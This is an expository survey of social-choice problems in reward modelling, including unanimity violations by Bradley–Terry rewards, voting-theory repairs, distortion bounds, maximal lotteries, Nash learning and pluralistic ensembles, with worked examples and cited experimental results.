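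A very large θ would separate the pair, but disagreement about other pairs rules that out. When evaluators dispute a pair, widening its reward gap lowers one part of the loss and raises another, so a huge gap produces a high loss whichever answer it favors. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe the resulting limit on θ as a budget. Pairs that differ in a common direction, or by a long distance, have the most influence over how the budget is used.

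Limiting the size of a linear reward model's parameter vector θ can make the model reverse a preference even when there is only one evaluator. Suppose the answers lie at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the evaluator scores each by its dot product with (0.5, 1). This person ranks the first answer highest, the third next and the second last. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is almost exactly (1, 0), which puts the second answer above the third.

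The failure depends heavily on the distance between the two answers. If the worked example's copies are ten times farther from the originals, at (1.9, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−0.1, 0.2), the fitted model ranks the copy of c correctly. Even a failure limited to nearly identical answers can be harmful, because two medical answers that lie close together may give different doses. Evaluators could all prefer the correct dose but disagree about tone and length, and the comparisons about tone and length could determine θ.

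### Repairs from voting theory

Ge and colleagues' first repair is to fit θ to the majority's choice on each pair, as some developers already do. This restores pairwise majority consistency. If some θ agrees with every majority, multiplying it by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which adds a fixed penalty to the loss. In the worked example, this method ranks the copy above c.

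But it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality in general, and neither does any other linear method that uses only majority verdicts. The proof uses nine answers, each described by four features. Eight lie at distance 1 from the origin, in both directions along each of the four axes, and the ninth lies at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The ninth answer's reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight always has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, so it ranks above the ninth.

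Ge and colleagues then choose a set of majority verdicts in which the ninth answer beats all the others. For each of the other eight answers, they construct a group of five evaluators who produce exactly those verdicts and who all prefer the ninth answer to that one. A method that uses only the verdicts cannot distinguish between these groups. Whichever answer it ranks above the ninth, one of the groups unanimously disagrees.

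The restriction to linear rankings also makes other rules lose properties they normally have. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual evaluators, respects unanimity in ordinary elections. Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity when it must choose only among rankings that some θ can produce.

Their own rule passes both tests because it enforces unanimity directly. It adapts the Copeland rule, and they call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

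1. Count the majority contests that each answer wins.
2. Go through the answers from the highest count to the lowest. Give first place to the first one that some θ can rank at the top while also ranking every unanimous pair correctly.
3. Keep that place fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

Each check is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers, so 1,000 answers could require about half a million checks. The rule requires only the majority's choice on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities and unanimous pairs from samples, or inferring each person's full ranking from a few comparisons. Sampling could identify most majorities fairly well, but unanimity is harder to establish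 because a sample without dissenters doesn't show that the whole population agrees.

The rule also assumes that each evaluator's ranking comes from some direction in the feature space. If that is false, there may be no θ that ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly, in which case the rule returns nothing, as Nasipuri and colleagues note. Their alternative adds a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. A solution always exists, and a single linear program can find it. But the corrections apply only to answers in the training data, so a developer has to score new answers with θ alone, which may still reverse unanimous pairs. A second version of their method therefore also penalizes θ for the comparisons it gets wrong without the corrections.

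### Larger models and more even data

Most developers would rather keep minimizing a loss, since their training systems already do so. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers can do this without violating unanimity, either with a more flexible reward function or by changing the comparisons.

A more flexible reward function can still overrule a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, there is a set of answers on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference, even with only two features and three evaluators. The construction uses 4 answers for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so a more flexible function can handle one dataset and still fail on a larger one. The disputed answers tightly constrain the function near the unanimous pair, much as the 14 disputed pairs constrain θ in the worked example. Hollender and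 Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are bounded.

They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the type of network used in language models, can fail in the same way. Their theorems assume fixed features, but as Halpern and colleagues point out, developers often train the features along with the final layer. The results still show that using a moderately larger scoring function on fixed features does not guarantee that a reward model will respect a unanimous preference.

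Changing the data is more promising. The difference between two answers has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear reward is Pareto optimal if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two evaluators have different directions. With such data, an evaluator's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that evaluator's direction, and a smaller angle lowers the loss. If θ ranked a unanimous pair wrongly, it could be turned toward the preferred answer in a way that reduced its angle to every evaluator's direction, so it could not have been the best fit. The guarantee covers every possible pair, including answers absent from the training data, which is the kind of condition Dai and Fleisig asked for.

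Both requirements matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the directions are even but the lengths vary, and unanimity fails. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the worked example, this alone ranks the copy above c, because c and its copy are 100 times closer together than a and c. However, a trivial difference between two paraphrases then counts as much as a large difference between two answers. Covering all directions evenly is harder, particularly with hundreds of features, and may require new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many.

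Even perfectly uniform data does not restore pairwise majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a loss. Suppose two groups have different directions. Majority consistency requires θ to switch from following the first group completely to following the second completely when the first group's share of the votes falls from 51% to 49%. A developer may well prefer a compromise. In the worked example, Ge and colleagues' rule outputs the larger group's ranking in full, and the other third of evaluators have no effect. The case for requiring a reward model to respect unanimous preferences is much stronger.

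### Written principles as voters

Halpern and colleagues argue that violating unanimity matters even though large groups rarely agree unanimously, because a method that does so ignores the clearest signal evaluators can give. Hollender and Kraiczy offer a more practical reason to care about these violations. They treat written principles as the voters, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a language model judge answers by a list of principles. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each one "votes" for the answer that satisfies it better. A violation of Pareto optimality then means that answer B gets a higher reward than answer A, even though A is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

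Three principles will agree far more often than thousands of people will. It is also more plausible to assume that a principle is a direction than that a person is, since interpretability research has found that some high-level concepts correspond roughly to directions in a language model's internal features. A language model can easily judge the same pair by each principle in turn, so a developer could list the unanimous pairs and check whether the fitted reward ranks them the same way. Treating principles as voters fits a short list best, because a constitution with dozens of principles would produce fewer unanimous verdicts.

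### How often it happens

The theorems prove that some set of answers and evaluators leads to a reversal, but they don't establish how common such sets are. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured this for linear rewards. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to help small groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 cases, five participants ranked four statements. They sampled cases, converted each question and statement into 768 features with a text-embedding model, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. They also repeated the experiment with fewer features. The table compares Bradley–Terry with the version of their method that penalizes θ for wrong comparisons, using θ alone for both.

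| Statements | Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, their method | Other majorities reversed, Bradley–Terry | Other majorities reversed, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 17.3% |
| 2,000 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
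| 2,000 | 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

With all 768 features, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed about one unanimous pair in 45. The paper's method reversed far fewer with the same features, so most of those reversals were avoidable. With several smaller feature sets, however, it reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry did, and its advantage came from pairs where the majority was not unanimous. Both methods made fewer errors as the number of features grew and the number of statements stayed fixed, as expected if the shared parameters cause the problem.

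These rates are for pairs in the data used for fitting, and rates for new statements could differ. Some of the Bradley–Terry errors may also come from the fitting procedure, which stopped after at most 100 steps and kept every weight between −1 and 1. In addition, five people agreeing doesn't mean a whole population would. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, whereas random rankings would make about 6% unanimous, so chance may explain some of the agreement but probably not most of it. A reward model that also learns its features could have a much lower rate, particularly on its training data. Developers could measure the rate by having several people judge the same held-out pairs and counting how often the model reverses a unanimous choice.

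## Methods that keep disagreement in the trained model

A reward model gives each answer a single number, which cannot represent people's disagreement or how strongly each side feels, even if the model correctly ranks every pair of answers on which everyone agrees. Some researchers have calculated how much worse off this can leave people on average, and others have designed training methods that preserve the disagreement.

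### The cost in average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a measure from voting theory called distortion. They treat a policy as assigning a probability to each possible answer. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method delivers, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2.5 means that average utility could be as low as 40% of what was achievable.

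Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each evaluator follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how strongly choices depend on utility. At β = 5, an evaluator picks the higher-utility answer 73% of the time when the two utilities differ by 0.2, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

If each evaluator judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

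(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a coin toss. Suppose 20% of evaluators value answer X at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value X at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The small group almost always picks X, the large group picks it 38% of the time, and overall X wins half of its comparisons. So do all the other answers, and nothing in the data singles X out. But X has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. With many answers to choose from, any method will usually miss X.

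| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the base model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The unbounded case arises when developers choose the two answers in a pair together rather than independently. Without a limit on drift, RLHF gives the Borda winner, so only the order of the rewards matters. Adding a limit makes the policy's probabilities depend on the sizes of the rewards too, and those sizes can be badly wrong. A fairly small change, capping the fitted rewards before training the policy, may fix much of this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a result by Oko and colleagues (2026) that the cap keeps distortion at order β, provided that both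 answers in each pair come independently from the base model.

These are worst cases and rest on strong assumptions. Gölz and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, the same β for everyone, and utilities that can be compared between people. They also treat each prompt separately, which ignores the problems caused by shared parameters. The model has the odd but correct implication that the bound gets worse as evaluators become more reliable, because an evaluator who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is, whereas hesitation reveals that two answers are close in value.

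### Asking the same person again

Asking each evaluator twice can help developers tell hesitation from firm disagreement, since only hesitant people often switch their answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, in linear preference models, two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild structural conditions.

Without such conditions, two comparisons per evaluator may be too few. In the population above, 31% of evaluators would pick X over another answer both times and 31% would reject it both times. This would show that evaluators really disagree, but not which side cares more. A third comparison would help, since 24% would pick X all three times and only 19% would reject it all three times.

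Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how the number of repeats depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must detect. They study users' rankings of AI models, but the same mathematics applies to rankings of answers. An obvious method estimates each person's utility gap from their repeated choices, caps the estimate at the largest possible gap, and averages over people. The cap biases the estimate when someone's true gap is the largest possible, because chance errors can then only lower it. Adding more people doesn't cancel this bias, so the method needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ².

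Aiyer and Shao's correction reduces the number of repeats needed to order log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. The uncorrected estimate for an answer that wins W of d repeats is log(W/(d − W))/β. They replace the logarithm with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The bias of the new estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

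Even a few repeats would be a change from current practice. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their theory also assumes that every repeat is a fresh judgment, but a person may remember their last answer and repeat it.

### Why richer features do not remove a cycle

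Repeated questions reveal how strong preferences are, but a reward model still cannot represent a majority cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into error from features that make different answers look the same and error from preferences that no single set of scores can fit.

In their example, three answers form a cycle, with each preferred to one of the others by two thirds of evaluators. With only one feature, the model can't distinguish the first and third answers, so it has to predict a 50–50 split between them. Adding a second feature distinguishes all three, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The best model predicts 50–50 for every pair with either set of features, so the extra feature only moves the error from the first part to the second part.

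Dong and colleagues also fitted rewards to ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, and often found the lowest total error at an intermediate number of features. This is weaker evidence against rich features than it seems, because a model that can distinguish more answers can also reproduce the scores of a coarser model. Its best possible fit to the same data is never worse, so any rise in error must come partly from how the researchers fitted the scores. The sounder conclusion is that better features eventually stop helping, and that representing a cycle requires something other than one score per answer.

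### Maximal lotteries

One alternative is a maximal lottery, which chooses among the answers at random, with probabilities taken from a two-player game. Each player names an answer. The first player's payoff is the majority margin, which is the percentage of evaluators who prefer the first player's answer minus the percentage who prefer the second's. The second player loses whatever the first wins. The lottery's probabilities are set so that a player who uses them does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The theory of zero-sum games guarantees that such probabilities exist.

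In the running example, A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 40. Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the probabilities. For the lottery to break even against each answer:

- Against A: 40 p(C) − 10 p(B) = 0
- Against B: 10 p(A) − 50 p(C) = 0
- Against C: 50 p(B) − 40 p(A) = 0

So p(B) is four times p(C), and p(A) is five times p(C). Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives A 50%, B 40% and C 10%. Every answer's expected margin against this lottery is zero, so no answer or other lottery beats it. A gets the largest share despite having the lowest Borda score, because each answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two.

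According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), maximal lotteries were the first method shown to satisfy both independence of irrelevant alternatives and independence of clones, which requires that exact copies make no difference. Independence of irrelevant alternatives applies here only to which of two lotteries the majority favors. The winning lottery still depends on C, since A would get all the probability if developers removed C.

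### From lotteries to language models

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this game to whole policies. Developers train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. They then train the language model to produce answers that beat those of an opponent, usually drawn from its own recent versions. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats. Halpern and colleagues note that, for one prompt with a fixed set of answers and no limit on drift, this policy is the maximal lottery.

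*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that training still leads to the maximal lottery when evaluators who like two answers equally have to pick one, as long as they pick at random. Their choices then add equally to both sides of the margin. Developers should shuffle the order of the answers, since people may otherwise favor whichever comes first.

The bigger problem is that a maximal lottery preserves little disagreement. If 51% of evaluators prefer A to each other answer, A gets all the probability, whatever the other 49% prefer. The lottery mixes answers only when there is a majority cycle or an exact tie. A developer who adopts Nash learning to protect minorities could therefore end up with a stricter majority rule than before, because a Borda count gives some credit to an answer that most people rank second.

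Near-copies can still cause problems. Suppose X and Y tie exactly, so that an even mixture of them is one of the maximal lotteries. If a slightly better wording of Y is added, and a few evaluators who preferred X to Y prefer this version to X, it narrowly beats X. If it also beats the original Y, it receives all the probability.

### Matching the population

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect several viewpoints. The model can present a range of reasonable views in one answer, which in the running example would mean explaining A, B and C together. It can let a user steer it toward a chosen view, in which case it would give whichever of the three the user asked for. Or it can give different answers as often as a given population would, which here means A 30% of the time, B 45% and C 25%.

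*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build the third kind. As Brodkey and colleagues summarize it, the method learns a collection of reward functions, called an ensemble, without information about who made which judgment. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score one higher should match the share of evaluators who prefer it. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a separate spread of scores, while an ensemble also records which scores for different answers belong together.

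Three reward functions, one for each row of the original table, reproduce every win rate in the running example when weighted 30%, 45% and 25%. Picking a reward function at random with these probabilities and returning the answer it scores highest produces A, B and C in the right proportions.

| Method | A | B | C | Evaluator gets first choice | Evaluator gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
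| Borda winner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 40% | 10% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 30% | 45% | 25% | 35.5% | 32% |

The last two columns give the chances for a randomly chosen evaluator. Always giving B does best on both, but A beats B in a majority vote by 55% to 45%. The ensemble gives every group its proportional share, and loses to B by about 55% to 45%. Only the lottery cannot be beaten in a majority vote, but it is the most likely to give people the answer they like least. The best choice depends on whether the developer wants broad acceptability, majority support or proportional representation.

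Win rates determine the ensemble here, but they don't always. If every pair splits 50–50, half the evaluators might rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half might rank B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both populations fit the data, but the ensemble should never give B for the first population or A for the second. Collecting two judgments from each person would distinguish the two populations.

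In the running example, sampling from the ensemble amounts to picking an evaluator at random and doing what that person wants, which economists call random dictatorship. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated how much utility it loses in choices between two options. The policy that maximizes average utility improves on a coin toss, and random dictatorship lost 26% of that improvement on a dataset of chatbot answers, 16% on kidney allocation and 42% on trolley problems. Its advantage is that evaluators have no reason to misreport their preferences. The loss can be much larger when most people are nearly indifferent and a few care a great deal, because the randomly chosen evaluator will usually side with the majority.

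### Guarantees for groups

A developer that knows something about its users can give different people different answers. This is simple if each user belongs to only one group, because the developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. But a user may be young, a parent and a coffee expert at once. K overlapping groups could form up to 2^K combinations, most with very little data.

In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method that handles overlapping groups with one comparison per person. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and repeats these steps:

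1. Mix the lotteries of all the groups that the next user belongs to, according to their weights.
2. Show that user two answers and record the choice.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery toward the winning answer and away from the losing one. Raise the group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture, and lower it if it did worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, it guarantees each group a distortion of at most about β/2, measured against the best single lottery for that group. Nash learning gives the same guarantee for the population as a whole. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response, and the limit on drift allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion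 approaches 1.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. They defined six overlapping groups by traits such as age, coffee expertise and having children. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. An untrained policy, which served all four coffees equally often, scored 1.12. Nash learning made the average person better off than the untrained policy did, but left several groups worse off.

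In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated 16 types of people rating six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The new method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and the untrained policy 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. In both tests the simulated evaluators always picked the answer they rated higher, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover, so the worst-case bounds are clearly pessimistic. But the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, and nobody has yet tried the method on a language model writing its own answers.

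### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues (revised August 2026) use a single model for everyone but require it to give each person a minimum level of welfare. They estimate each evaluator's weights on a list of features, as in linear social choice. They then describe a model by its impact, a vector of the average change in each feature when the model makes the choices instead of a coin toss. A person's welfare is the dot product of their weights and the impact, so each person's minimum is a linear constraint. The developer can use a linear program to find the highest average welfare that meets every minimum. This amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

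The experiment covered 2,387 evaluators who had each judged at least 20 pairs of chatbot answers, and it used 15 features. RLHF, random dictatorship and maximizing average welfare all left some people worse off than a coin toss would. When each person was guaranteed a minimum level of welfare, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped as the minimum rose. A small number of people accounted for most of that drop. If the minimum is zero, two evaluators who put exactly opposite weights on the features can block any gain for either of them, since whatever helps one harms the other.

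The estimates for individuals are rough. The fitted preferences predicted about 75% of held-out choices on this dataset. When the researchers split each person's data in half and used each half to calculate who makes whom worse off, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.39. Such limits would probably be more reliable for large groups than for single users.

### Inconsistent answers and narrow ones

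With randomization, a model may give two people different answers to the same question, or give one person contradictory answers when they ask twice. Developers can easily fix the second problem by making one random draw for each user and keeping it, which leaves the average results unchanged. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one set of parameters can match the average welfare of a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes, so developers don't have to switch between models.

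A model that randomizes its answers still treats people differently, and whether that is acceptable depends on the question. It seems harmless for the length of a summary and wrong for a drug dose. A model that gives each answer as often as people do would also repeat a false belief as often as people hold it. Randomizing therefore suits only questions with several acceptable answers, and someone has to decide which questions those are.

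Another worry about personalization is that people will see only what their group already likes. The group guarantees don't prevent this, because satisfying a user counts as success. They also leave out nosy preferences by assuming that users care only about their own answers. The limit on drift provides some protection by keeping every user's lottery close to the same reference. In the coffee experiment, no coffee could have more than about a 73% chance in anyone's lottery. A developer could also personalize tone and length while showing everyone a range of views on contested questions. Neither 2026 paper measured what users see over months of use, so it is still unclear how much personalization narrows it.
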